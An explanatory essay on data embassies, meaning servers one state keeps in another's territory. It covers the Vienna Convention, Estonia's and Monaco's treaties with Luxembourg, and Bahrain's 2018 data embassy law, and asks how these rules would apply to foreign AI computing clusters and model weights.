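# Data Embassies as a Model for AI Computing Abroad

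## Which state has authority over a server abroad

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps on another state's territory, under a promise that the host state's officials will not enter the premises or search or seize the servers. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, under a treaty the two governments signed in 2017, to hold backups of its state records. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India have since passed, drafted or proposed broader versions, some of which cover private companies and AI computing.

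A company from state A that runs AI servers in state B could receive conflicting orders from the two governments. A's government might order it to stop training a new model and give no foreign official access to it, while B's government orders it to continue training and hand over a copy. The legal questions are which order takes priority, and whether the answer would change if the building had the status of an embassy.

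If the state hosting a server and another state give conflicting orders about it, international law has no general rule for which order prevails. Both governments may have the right to give their orders, but only the host state can send police to the building.

The dispute is over a frontier AI cluster, one or more data centres large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. The cluster contains many thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce and expensive, and a state that restricts their export wants to know who uses them abroad. A training run is the long computation in which those chips build a model, and a government that fears the model, or wants it before a rival has it, will want a say in whether the run continues. The run produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Many states will never own such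 a site. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* starts from the premise that governments will depend on computing they cannot fully build, finance or control at home, and addresses how to govern that dependence.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, things and conduct. Lawyers distinguish the power to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from the power to compel obedience by entry, seizure or arrest (jurisdiction to enforce). The power of courts to hear cases mostly follows the power to make rules.

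The distinction carries over easily to computers. Jensen (2017) reviews *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a book in which an international group of legal experts worked out how existing international law applies to cyber activity. The book is not binding on states. According to the experts, a state may make rules for the computers and people on its territory, for activity that begins or ends there, and for activity that has a substantial effect there. It may also make rules for its own nationals wherever they are and, in narrower cases, for foreigners abroad, such as when they try to undermine its essential interests.

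So B's order to the company rests on territory and A's on nationality, since a company ordinarily has the nationality of the state where it registered. A may also have a territorial ground if engineers at headquarters start and control the training run from there. Such overlap is common. In one of the experts' examples, which Jensen repeats, a national of one state sits in a second and breaks into a server in a third to steal the bank details of people in a fourth, and all four states have jurisdiction.

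A state's authority to enforce its law is much narrower. It may do so at home, but abroad it needs the other government's consent or a specific permission in international law. Without either, A's inspectors cannot enter the data centre in B, even if A's order is valid. But A can fine the parent company, freeze its accounts in A, or prosecute the directors who live in A. These measures may put more pressure on a company with its head office and most of its money in A than a police raid in B would.

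Remote access makes it harder to tell whether a state is enforcing its law at home or abroad. Officials in A might open data on a server in B without leaving A. The experts treated this as an act at home if the data is available in A, even behind a password, and as an act abroad if nobody meant people in A to have it. Model weights could fit either case, since staff in A may log in to the cluster every day, or the company may have blocked its own head office from accessing the weights for security. The experts also left unclear whether A's power over its nationals extends to the data they create abroad.

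### An embassy is not foreign soil

Embassy status seems to settle which state has authority over a server abroad by treating the server hall as another country's territory, where only that country's law would apply. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017), an article on the Estonian project, similarly describes the aim as "a corner of Estonian sovereign territory in cyberspace".

An embassy stands on the host state's territory, and the host's law applies inside it, but the host's power to enforce that law there is restricted. In *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, explains that a mission is therefore liable for injuries to its guests, its junior staff can be held responsible for breaking the law there, and a diplomat who commits a crime faces prosecution at home. Yeong thinks the idea of a data embassy grew out of a misunderstanding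 of this point.

The wording of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* indicates that an embassy remains part of the host state's territory. In the Centre for International Law's text, Article 21 obliges the host to help the other state acquire premises "on its territory", meaning the host's. An older theory, exterritoriality, treated an embassy as though it lay outside the host country. By 1958, when the General Assembly's legal committee discussed the draft articles, governments tended to prefer a theory of "functional necessity", according to the United Nations record of the debate. Under that theory, diplomats receive only the privileges they need to work independently.

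Suspending enforcement can let a murderer escape arrest. In the 1980s, someone fired from the Libyan mission in London and murdered a policewoman. English law on murder applied inside the mission throughout, but everyone in the building left the country under immunity after Britain broke off diplomatic relations, as Denza recounts in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*.

### What the Vienna Convention protects

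Article 22 of the Vienna Convention makes the premises of a mission inviolable. The host state's agents may not enter without the consent of the head of mission, and the furnishings and other property inside are immune from search, requisition and seizure. The host state must also protect the premises against intruders. Denza notes that there is no exception for an emergency, or even for abuse of the premises.

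Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so a file stays protected even if a diplomat leaves it in a hotel room. Article 27 requires the host to permit and protect the mission's official messages, including those in code, and forbids it from ever opening or detaining the diplomatic bag.

The wireless transmitter is the one piece of equipment that needs the host's consent under Article 27, for a reason similar to present worries about data centres. In 1961 only technologically advanced states operated transmitters, and other governments feared that foreign missions would use them to broadcast propaganda from buildings beyond the host's control. A committee of the Vienna conference voted for wording that might have implied a right of inspection, against the wishes of all the major states. The final text was a compromise that kept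 the consent requirement and dropped the rest of the committee's wording. Denza calls this probably the most controversial issue at the conference.

Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), who both work at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguish inviolability from immunity, which are easily confused. Their paper, *Inviolability in the digital era*, is about the legal protection of data the ICRC holds. Immunity applies only when there is some link to legal proceedings, whereas inviolability applies even if no one has brought a case. Inviolability also requires the host to keep others out, as well as its own officials.

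Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, everyone who enjoys diplomatic privileges and immunities must still respect the host's laws and stay out of its internal affairs, and the mission must not use its premises in ways incompatible with its functions. A host that suspects a breach can expel diplomats or break off relations, but it cannot enter the premises to investigate without the mission's consent.

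If relations break down, Article 45 requires the host to "respect and protect" the premises, the property in them and the archives, even in armed conflict. The departing state may entrust them to a third state that the host accepts. This is perhaps the most valuable rule in the treaty for a government that wants a backup abroad, since it would need the backup in a crisis. However, the wording is weaker than Article 22's because it does not repeat the ban on entry.

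### Servers in a rented data centre

A government would struggle to claim its rented server racks as part of its embassy. The Vienna Convention defines a mission's premises broadly, including parts of buildings regardless of who owns them, but they must be used for the purposes of the mission. Article 3 lists those purposes as representing the state, protecting its nationals, negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. The list is open-ended, but a rack that stores a land registry performs none of these functions, and one that trains a language model is even further from them. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* presents Jovan Kurbalija's argument that the phrase "digital embassy" is a misnomer. Article 12 adds a practical obstacle by requiring the host's express consent before a mission opens an office in another locality.

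Raab-Gray and Marelli offer a test for international organisations that borrows the Convention's definition. If an organisation has dedicated servers in someone else's data centre, that part of the building could arguably count as its premises, but not if the provider processes its data on machines shared with other customers. They add that nobody has yet explicitly endorsed the idea that a data centre can be premises. Cloud companies commonly run many customers' work on the same hardware, so much of their business would fail this test.

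Archives are the more promising category, because Article 24 protects them wherever they are. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite several legal scholars who would extend this protection to electronic storage. Two of them, Buchan and Tsagourias, would count data as part of an international organisation's archives for as long as the organisation can access, change, delete or transfer it, even if a contractor holds it. But Article 24 concerns the archives of the mission. A population register belongs to the state at large, and a company's model weights belong to neither the mission nor the state. Dominelli (2021), in *Internet and eDiplomacy*, reports that the meaning of "premises" and "archives" in digital cases is still debated.

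The Tallinn experts reached a similar conclusion. According to Jensen, a majority thought that inviolability protects diplomatic equipment away from the mission if it serves diplomatic purposes. The group would not extend this protection to "virtual embassies", diplomatic presences that exist only online, unless the servers hosting them are on mission premises. An AI cluster is physical, so this limit matters less here than the requirement that the equipment serve diplomatic purposes.

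The absolute ban on entry in Article 22 suits a detached building better than a shared data centre, where a fire in one customer's racks threatens everyone's and may start when none of that customer's staff are on site, such as at night. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg therefore presumes consent to enter its data centre in a fire or similar emergency. Raab-Gray and Marelli point out that the clause on the ICRC's ordinary premises has no such exception.

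Practitioners have mostly concluded that the old treaty is not enough. Ian Walden, a law professor whom Microsoft quotes, thought one could read the Convention to cover data embassies but doubted that a host would treat a server rack like a consular post. Laura Kask, then a legal officer in the Estonian government, explained that Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court, so it negotiated its own agreement with Luxembourg. Three partners at the law firm Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, also call it risky to rely on the diplomatic treaties alone. They want a binding agreement that defines the protected space, gives the data the status of archives, provides for moving the data out when the arrangement ends, and sends disputes to a body such as an arbitral tribunal.

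### State immunity and the commercial exception

State immunity, which does not depend on embassies, also protects a state from being sued in another state's courts. Most countries now apply a restrictive version that covers governmental acts but not commercial ones, as the former British ambassador Antony Stokes explains in *Immunity in cyberspace*, published in the newsletter Ambassador at Large (2026).

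That exception matters a great deal for AI because most AI clusters belong to private firms, which have no state immunity of their own. B's courts can order such a firm to disclose records, its creditors can try to seize its chips, and B's police can search the site with a warrant. A state-owned company that rented computing to customers would be doing business, so its owner could expect little protection for that either. The case is harder when a government rents chips to train a model for its own army. Lawyers have long argued over whether to judge such a deal by its nature, which is an ordinary rental, or by its purpose, which is military.

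A state can also lose immunity in cases unrelated to trade. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi and another* (2026), two Bahraini activists living in London alleged that Bahrain's agents had infected their laptops with spyware. Bahrain claimed state immunity. British law lifts that immunity for personal injury caused by an act in the UK, but Bahrain argued that its agents would have been abroad. The court ruled against Bahrain by three to two. According to CMS's *State immunity and remote cyber operations*, the court held that the exception can apply where the act is manipulating a computer located in the UK.

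For this purpose, a hack takes place where the machine is. The ruling gives a host state's courts some jurisdiction over a foreign government that remotely tampers with computers there. That jurisdiction is limited because the ruling concerns personal injury, and a government that remotely wiped a company's model weights would not physically injure anyone. Ambassador at Large also records a dissenting view that the decision blurs the line between an act and its effects.

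### Host state, guest state and operator's home state

The company in the opening example had to deal with two governments, and a data embassy can involve a third. The Asian Business Law Institute and Singapore Academy of Law (2024) define the arrangement in terms of a host state, where the servers are located, and a guest state, where the data comes from. More broadly, the guest state is the one whose immunities or laws the host agrees to recognise inside the site. Neither term covers the operator's home state, where the company that runs the servers is registered or has its controlling owners. The guest state and the operator's home state are the same when a government runs its own servers, but may differ when it hires a foreign cloud company.

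The difference matters because a host can give up only its own powers. B can promise guest state C that B's police will stay out, but it cannot make promises on behalf of A. CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a reference page from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes an April 2024 position paper in which Austria accepts that a data embassy enjoys inviolability but notes that data embassy agreements bind only their parties. General diplomatic law may not bind other states either, since the Tallinn experts split on whether states other than the host must respect the inviolability of diplomatic archives at rest on private servers.

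B's promise also raises the problem of who will investigate a breach or an accident at the site. If the host will not, Yeong argues, the guest state has to, and it cannot easily do so from another country. Responsibility to other states for harm the servers cause is a separate question. It depends on the rules for when an act counts as a state's own (attribution) and how much care a state must take to prevent harm from places it controls (due diligence).

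Suppose country C keeps its tax records and a government AI model in country B, on machines operated by a company from country A. A court in A orders the company to produce C's files, and an employee at headquarters copies them over the network. B has not broken its agreement with C, because no official has entered the building, and the agreement does not apply to that employee. A technical measure might still protect the files, such as encrypting them with keys that only C holds, but encryption becomes harder to maintain once the machines have to compute on the data as well as store it.

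## Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg involves only two governments. Luxembourg, the host state, supplies the room, and Estonia, the guest state, owns and controls the machines, so there is no foreign operator whose home courts could order a copy of the files. Luxembourg's parliament published its full dossier on the treaty, which shows what the host government thought it was agreeing to.

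### How the treaty came about

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks disabled many of Estonia's public and private services over 22 days (Cerulus and O’Regan, 2026, *L’Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*). The attackers brought down 58 websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia blamed Russia. It lost no data, but it had to disconnect from the internet for a while, so nobody abroad could reach its government's services. In a case file, the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) traces the idea of a data embassy to this episode.

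Estonia has 1.3 million people, a 294-kilometre border with Russia and an almost paperless administration. If an invader destroyed its registers, there would be few paper originals to rebuild them from. At first the government put copies of some registers on servers in its embassies, where the Vienna Convention already protected them, but the embassies were short of space, as Postimees' *Estonia to establish digital embassies* explains. The government also stored less critical material, such as information on the road system, in Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial clouds, according to the German broadcaster DW.

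Sensitive records were harder to move. Gizmodo's *Backing up an entire nation is unsurprisingly difficult* describes the legal problems of storing citizens' private data abroad as far from trivial. Estonia worked with Microsoft on a system of "digital continuity" to keep vital government systems accessible during an attack. It also negotiated with the United Kingdom about keeping terabytes of records there, including birth records, property deeds and the electoral roll. Taavi Kotka, then Estonia's cyber chief, said of the plan, "We have a very aggressive neighbor," a remark that DatacenterDynamics' *Estonia plans UK backup to protect government data from Russia* quotes from the Financial Times.

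The project with Luxembourg began in 2015. Ministries of the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 November 2016, and the prime ministers, Jüri Ratas and Xavier Bettel, signed the treaty on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023) records that Luxembourg's deputies approved it by 58 votes to 2 on 14 November 2017. The approving law followed on 1 December. EWR Online's *Estonia Will Set Up Data Embassy in Luxembourg* (2018) reported that Estonia's ratification bill passed its first reading in February 2018. Estonia's parliament later ratified the treaty.

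Luxembourg hoped to gain mainly in reputation. Its digital strategy, presented in December 2014, aimed to make the country a centre of digital trust in Europe or even the world. Luxembourg already housed data centres for international organisations, including one that the European Commission had moved there from Brussels. The government told parliament that the treaty's privileges would neither cost the state money nor earn it any. The minutes of the foreign affairs committee give better capacity and infrastructure as the main reason for states to host data abroad. This reason fits the Estonian case poorly, because Estonia's purpose was to keep a copy of its data beyond an invader's reach.

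The Conseil d'État, which reviews Luxembourg's bills, had no comment on the text of the treaty. It objected only that part of the bill's title was in English, because the country's laws must be in French. The committee translated the date and place of signature but left the treaty's title in English. The Conseil's opinion therefore doesn't address harder questions, such as which law applies inside the data embassy.

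On the day of the vote, Fernand Kartheiser, a deputy from the opposition party ADR, noted in a motion that the drafters of the Vienna Convention could not have foreseen digital developments. He described the new treaty as a possible model for partially updating the international conventions and asked the government to take initiatives abroad toward such an update.

### What the site holds

The servers are in a data centre of LuxConnect, a company owned by the Luxembourg state. The building has a Tier IV certificate, the highest grade, which means that its components and distribution circuits have spares and a breakdown should not interrupt the computers. According to a factsheet from e-Estonia, the country's official showcase for digital government, Estonia chose ten datasets for backup:

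- the e-file system of the courts
- the treasury information system
- the electronic land registry
- the land cadastral registry
- the registry of taxable persons
- the business registry
- the population registry
- the registry of identity documents
- the national pension insurance registry
- the State Gazette, which publishes the laws

With these records, a government in exile could show who its citizens were, who owned a house or a company, who had paid into a pension, and what the law was on the day of the invasion. The treasury and tax data would help it keep collecting and spending money.

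Luxembourg's government had planned to open the site in early 2018. Estonia moved the first four databases, including the land and business registries, in early June 2019, and meant to move the other six by September, according to Euronews (2019). The site may hold real-time copies of some registers and periodic backups of others.

The site is still mainly a backup. The factsheet described a planned second phase in which some databases would go live, and Estonia is now working on this. Cole (2026), in *NATO state drawing up doomsday plan after sealing border with Russia*, describes preparations for a scenario of "boots on the ground and we cannot operate". The government is building secure applications on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and on its own state platform. Tõnu Grünberg, one of the plan's architects, told Politico that the transfer to the Luxembourg site and other places in Europe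 was under way (Cerulus and O'Regan). Allan Allmere, an adviser at the justice and digital ministry, said the first task was to make sure the state's data survived, and the next was to keep the state running on that data in a crisis.

In 2017 the committee heard that an online attack on the site was fairly unlikely because the site would have no link to the internet. A system that serves citizens directly needs some link, even if it passes through other machines first. An attacker could then try to disable the site from abroad, and the promise to keep Luxembourg's police out of the room would not prevent that.

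### What Luxembourg promised

The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* has a short preamble and ten articles. The preamble places the treaty "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention, but the next line calls the Convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site is not an embassy in legal or diplomatic terms and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to the agreement. Estonia therefore cannot simply rely on the Convention to fill gaps in the treaty, although a tribunal might consult it to interpret a phrase that the drafters borrowed.

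Articles 1 and 2 define what the treaty protects and set out the rental arrangement. The premises are a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for hosting Estonian data, information systems and equipment, so the treaty would not protect racks that Estonia rented from a private firm elsewhere in Luxembourg. Luxembourg must supply the premises in full working condition and give Estonia's authorised representative access. Estonia pays for the lease on terms agreed between the two states' IT authorities.

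The agreement defines "equipment" as assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. The definition also requires the two authorities to agree, but it is unclear whether they must agree on the machines or on the data and systems stored on them. Either way, Luxembourg has a say in what goes into the room. A government that wanted to fill such a room with AI chips would have to show that they meet this definition. It could argue that a state-owned AI model is an "information system", but a definition based on storage fits a backup better than a training run.

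Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Attachment and execution are court procedures for freezing or taking property to satisfy a claim. No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter without prior approval from Estonia's representative. But the treaty, like the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The treaty does not specify who decides whether an emergency exists, and in practice the official seeking to enter would decide.

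The treaty bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the data embassy without Estonia's authorisation. Luxembourg's government described the ban more broadly to parliament, saying that nobody may enter without that authorisation. Private intruders are instead covered by Article 4, which requires Luxembourg to take all appropriate measures against intrusion or damage within its territory. Measures count as appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself.

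Under that standard, if Luxembourg guards its own systems badly, it may guard Estonia's equally badly without breaking the treaty. The government told parliament that the building's physical security would meet NATO standards, but the article does not mention NATO. It is also unclear whether "intrusion" includes hacking. Article 4 protects "the premises", which the treaty defines as a physical space, so Estonia would have to argue that entering a server over the network counts as intruding into the room.

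Under Article 5, the equipment and licences that Estonia installs to operate the data centre count as Estonian assets and are immune from every form of legal process. This immunity is broader than ordinary state immunity because it has no commercial exception. Estonia's creditors therefore could not have a Luxembourg court seize the servers, even over an unpaid business debt. A court in a third country would still apply its own rules on immunity, but its bailiffs could not seize servers in Luxembourg.

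Article 6 treats all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room as archives of the Republic of Estonia and makes them inviolable. This avoids arguments over whether a land registry belongs to a diplomatic mission's archives. The article also gives the site the same treatment as a diplomatic mission for official communications, and the same priority if communications fail. It allows Estonia to use any code or encryption and forbids censorship.

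Encryption may be the most useful of these rights because it still works if Luxembourg breaks the agreement. However, it cannot stop someone from destroying the data or switching off the power.

The treaty protects archives less broadly than the Vienna Convention in one respect, because Article 6 covers only data stored "in the premises". If an Estonian technician carries a backup tape out of the building, Estonia would have to rely on the separate rules for couriers and official communications, which extend to storage devices. The treaty does not cover a copy on a commercial cloud elsewhere in Europe at all, so Estonia's move to live services on several platforms will leave part of its digital state without this protection.

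### Permitted use, governing law and exit

Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems, or with other rules of international law. Parliament's committee read the article as a guarantee that Estonia could not use the site for anything else, but Luxembourg has no right to inspect it. If Luxembourg suspected that Estonia was attacking another country's networks from the site, it could ask for an explanation, begin arbitration or give notice to end the treaty. General treaty law might let it suspend the agreement sooner after a serious breach, but it would have to prove the breach without inspecting the machines.

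Under Article 8, the agreement is governed by international and European Union law, supplemented "where applicable" by Luxembourg's laws and regulations. The article does not mention Estonian law. According to the committee's report, this wording allows Luxembourg's tax rules to apply, including a value added tax exemption for supplies connected with diplomatic relations, without the treaty having to list them.

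Some descriptions of the project are hard to reconcile with this article. On its website, the Government of Luxembourg calls data centres of this kind the "sovereign territory" of the country that owns the data. That contradicts the explanation Luxembourg gave its parliament in 2017, and the treaty transfers no territory. The Datasphere Initiative's *How data embassies can promote data security for all* describes the data as under the jurisdiction of the country it belongs to. Peterkorp, an Estonian interviewed by Microsoft, similarly said, "We have jurisdiction over that data."

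Peterkorp's claim is correct in a limited sense. Estonia can make rules for its own registers and the officials who run them, wherever the servers are, and could do so before it signed the treaty. The treaty does not make that jurisdiction exclusive, so Luxembourg's law applies as well.

This overlap causes little trouble between Estonia and Luxembourg because much of their law is the same. Digital Watch notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation governs data protection in Estonia, alongside a national act, and Luxembourg is subject to it too. If the host and guest states had opposite rules on privacy, or on which AI models are legal, much more would depend on how the words "where applicable" were interpreted.

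Disputes that the two governments cannot resolve by negotiation or another agreed method go to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each state appoints one within two months of a request for arbitration, and those two choose a president who is a national of neither state. If the appointments are not complete within three months, either state may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make them. The tribunal's decision is final and binding. However, Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars member states from settling disputes about EU law outside the EU's own procedures, so a dispute over data protection might have to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

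Only the two governments can use this procedure. An Estonian whose land record disappeared, or a company whose tax file leaked, would have to seek a remedy in the ordinary courts, which could not order a search of the room.

Article 9 allows amendments by written agreement, so the two states could add AI computing to the treaty. Under Article 10, either state may end the treaty with 24 months' written notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives, equipment and licences only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives until it can pass them to a legal representative of Estonia.

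Two years is long enough to move ten registers to another country. A large AI cluster would be harder to move, because the guest would need to find a site with a comparable electricity supply and ship the hardware there, or leave the hardware behind and take only the model weights.

### Crimes, tenants and harm to others

The treaty limits what Luxembourg's officials may do but contains little on how to handle wrongdoing inside the data embassy. Suppose an Estonian technician copies part of the population registry and sells it. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the agreement gives no privileges or immunities to natural persons. The police could therefore arrest the technician in the street, and a Luxembourg court could try the case. An accredited diplomat at an ordinary embassy would normally be immune from both arrest and prosecution.

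The evidence would be harder to get because the access logs are part of the inviolable archives and the machine is immune from legal process. Luxembourg would have to ask Estonia for both, and the treaty does not require Estonia to provide them. Estonia would probably cooperate in this example because it is the victim, but it would have less reason to if the technician had acted on its orders.

The text also makes no provision for private tenants. The minutes of the October 2017 committee meeting record that private companies cannot have immunity (the word printed is "unité", evidently a slip for "immunité"). Luxembourg was unwilling to offer it to them, and this limit keeps the arrangement simple. The premises are for Estonian data and the equipment must belong to the Estonian state, so a start-up in Tallinn could not rent space there and claim immunity for its servers.

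The boundary is open to dispute because Article 6 applies according to who stores the data, not who owns it. If the Estonian government kept a copy of a company's model weights on its own machines, it could argue that they were now state archives. Luxembourg would reply that the premises are meant for Estonian data and information systems, and that a company's product is neither. This would hardly matter for a few files, but with a frontier model, the immunity of a very valuable private asset might depend on which reading a tribunal preferred.

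The treaty also has no procedure for harm to third states. If someone used the servers to attack a hospital in Finland, Estonia would probably be in breach of Article 7, but only Luxembourg could take it to arbitration. Finland is not a party to the treaty, so it would have to rely on general international law. The drafters were writing rules for a backup, and a backup such as a land registry on a disconnected server is unlikely to harm a third state.

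### Monaco's version

Monaco later signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg. The two governments signed a declaration of intent on 6 December 2018, and Pierre Dartout, Monaco's minister of state, and Xavier Bettel signed a treaty on 15 July 2021, according to the Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021). Luxembourg's parliament approved it on 9 November 2022. The bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), presents Monaco's data centre as following Estonia's example. The Conseil d'État again had no comments on the substance, according to the committee's report.

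Monaco's data embassy in Luxembourg has nearly the same central protections as Estonia's. DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022) describes premises that are for Monaco's exclusive use and that Luxembourg's administrative, judicial, military and police officials may not enter. The premises are also exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution.

Monaco stores data abroad partly because of its geography. A recommended security standard calls for 120 kilometres between two storage sites, which is impossible within Monaco's territory of no more than two square kilometres. Monaco is concerned about natural disasters as well as cyberattacks. Its site at Bissen holds a digital twin of its sovereign cloud, meaning a working copy of the government's whole computing environment, whereas Estonia began with ten selected datasets.

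Monaco is outside the European Union, so it shares less law with Luxembourg than Estonia does. Monaco also seems to have given more thought to offences. LawNet's *Data Embassies*, a legal study of several of these arrangements, has a chapter on "data embassy crimes" in Monaco but no equivalent for Estonia. It makes sense for the guest state to set such rules, because it controls the logs and can discipline the staff.

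Other governments are considering the same approach. On 12 November 2026 the United Kingdom and Norway announced that they might set up digital embassies in each other's countries to keep their data safe, according to Cerulus and O’Regan.

### Can a state be sovereign in someone else's building?

In a 2026 paper on the Estonian case, Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty abroad if it combines new technology with carefully tailored international law, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). This challenges the European debate on digital sovereignty, which tends to assume that a state can exercise sovereignty effectively only on its own territory. In Estonia's case, a *sui generis* (one-of-a-kind) treaty regime gives the data centre diplomatic status and so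 keeps it under Estonia's sovereign control rather than Luxembourg's.

Recent wars support the practical side of this argument. *European cloud adoption for national security*, by RUSI, a London defence institute, reports that Ukraine kept its registers running through cyber and physical attacks by hosting them in the cloud. In October 2026, Ukraine struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex. A state whose only servers are at home can lose them to a missile. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, told Politico that keeping everything within its borders does not make a country stronger.

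"Diplomatic status" is stronger than the wording of the treaty. Article 6 treats the site's communications like those of a diplomatic mission, and the ban on entry resembles the one for embassies, but no article declares the site a mission or confers diplomatic status on it as a whole. Luxembourg's government denied that it was an embassy. Rachovitsa partly concedes this by describing the regime as *sui generis*, and the disagreement may be mostly about labels, but it would matter in a dispute with a third state. If the site had diplomatic status under general international law, other states might also have to respect it to some degree. If only the bilateral treaty protects it, other states have no obligations under that treaty, and Estonia would have to rely on other rules. Rachovitsa looks for such rules in diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty.

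Estonia is largely sovereign in the room in the sense that it decides who may read, change or remove its registers. The treaty secures much of this control, and encryption secures much of the rest. But Estonia does not have sovereignty in the sense of supreme legal authority over a place. Luxembourg provides the room, has a say in what goes into it, applies its own law there where relevant, and can end the arrangement with two years' notice. Estonia has agreed to these terms, and a state can exercise its sovereignty by making such an agreement, but the arrangement still depends on Luxembourg honouring it.

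A host can also put pressure on a data embassy without entering it, by cutting off the power or cooling its computers need. In Luxembourg this would breach Article 2 of the treaty, which requires the premises to be in full working condition, but Estonia's remedy would be an arbitration that takes months. An outage that long is tolerable for a backup while Tallinn still has its own copies. It is more dangerous for live services after an invasion, when those copies may be gone.

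An invasion would also raise the question of who represents Estonia. The treaty lets Estonia name its authorised representative through diplomatic channels, and that person controls entry to the room. If Russia occupied the country, a government in exile and an administration installed by the occupier might each name a representative and ask for the data. The occupier's administration might also give notice to end the treaty. The treaty has no rule for deciding between rival governments, so Luxembourg would have to choose. As a fellow member of the EU and NATO, it would almost certainly recognise the government in exile.

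## Bahrain's 2018 law and the drone strikes of March 2026

Estonia and Monaco each negotiated a treaty with Luxembourg before moving any data there. Bahrain offers foreign customers legal protection without a treaty. Its 2018 law puts data that foreign companies and public bodies keep in approved Bahraini data centres under the law of their home state, provided Bahrain has approved that state. Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law* (2026) describes Bahrain as the first country to do this. Such a law is a host statute, a law by which a state lets foreign law govern certain data on its soil.

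Bahrain's motive was mainly commercial. The country has less oil and gas than its neighbours, and its budget deficit rose sharply after oil prices collapsed in late 2014, according to *Sovereign Data* (Mogielnicki, 2020), a study for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. The government began moving its own computing to the cloud to save money, and it wanted foreign customers for the data centres that would follow. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, opened three data centres in Bahrain in July 2019.

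Mogielnicki compares the 2018 law to the Gulf's free zones, such as the Dubai International Financial Centre, which attract foreign investors by offering a separate legal framework. The comparison is a good one, except that the host of a free zone writes the special rules itself, while Bahrain agreed to apply rules that foreign parliaments write and can change without consulting it.

### Who may use the law

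Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs provides a four-page English version of *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* for guidance, but the official text is the Arabic one in the Official Gazette. The law defines a customer as an entity that exists under the law of an approved foreign state and has a contract with a cloud provider. Public and private entities can both qualify, including ministries, banks and AI companies. Bahrain wrote the law largely for private firms, which Luxembourg refused to protect. An individual cannot be a customer, but personal data that people entrust to a qualifying company counts as the company's content.

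The law protects "customer content", which includes software, data, text, audio, video and images that the customer or its users transfer to the provider, as well as any "computational results" they obtain from the service. Model weights are the result of a computation, so a foreign company that rented chips in Bahrain to train a model could argue that the weights fall under its home state's law. The chips would not fall under that law, because they belong to the provider and are not content.

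However, the definitions exclude some of the firms most likely to build a frontier AI cluster. The provider must offer its services to the public, and the customer must have a contract with the provider. A foreign AI company that built a data centre in Bahrain purely for its own use would meet neither condition. Registering a Bahraini subsidiary to sign a contract with a cloud company would not help, because the subsidiary would exist under Bahraini law and so would not be foreign.

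### Orders from foreign courts

Section 3 places customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the courts and public authorities of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established". If a company is registered in one approved state and has its head office in another, both states might have jurisdiction over its content, and the law has no rule for choosing between them.

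The foreign authorities may issue binding orders to the customer or the provider, including orders to give access to content, disclose it, preserve it or maintain its integrity. A provider that receives such an order does not need Bahrain's permission to comply, but it must inform Bahrain's Attorney General in writing as soon as practicable and supply a copy, even if the order was made in a confidential investigation.

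If the provider does not comply, the foreign court or authority can ask Bahrain for help. The competent judge and the Attorney General "shall" then order enforcement. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Digital Trade Acceleration Initiative Country Report* (2025) understates this duty, saying that they "can" enforce such orders. Courts that enforce foreign judgments can usually refuse if the result would offend their own public policy, but section 3 contains no such exception.

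Bahrain must enforce only final orders, meaning those that can no longer be appealed. If a guest state feared that someone was about to steal a model's weights, its court would probably issue an interim order to lock them down, which the company could still appeal. The order would bind the provider under section 3, but Bahrain would not have to enforce it until the appeals were over, and the weights might be stolen by then.

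The law would resolve part of the conflict between states A and B described at the start of the first section. If B were Bahrain and A an approved state, Bahrain would have given up its power to demand a copy of the model, and A's order to keep foreign officials out would prevail. It is less clear who would prevail if A ordered the company to stop training and Bahrain ordered it to continue. A could argue that a training run counts as processing content. Bahrain could reply that the order was about the use of machines and electricity, which the law does not mention.

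A third government may also have a claim to jurisdiction. If a Spanish bank stores files with AWS in Bahrain, the law gives Spain "exclusive" jurisdiction over them, which means that Bahrain gives up its own. But the law cannot make the United States, where AWS has its headquarters, give up any claim it has.

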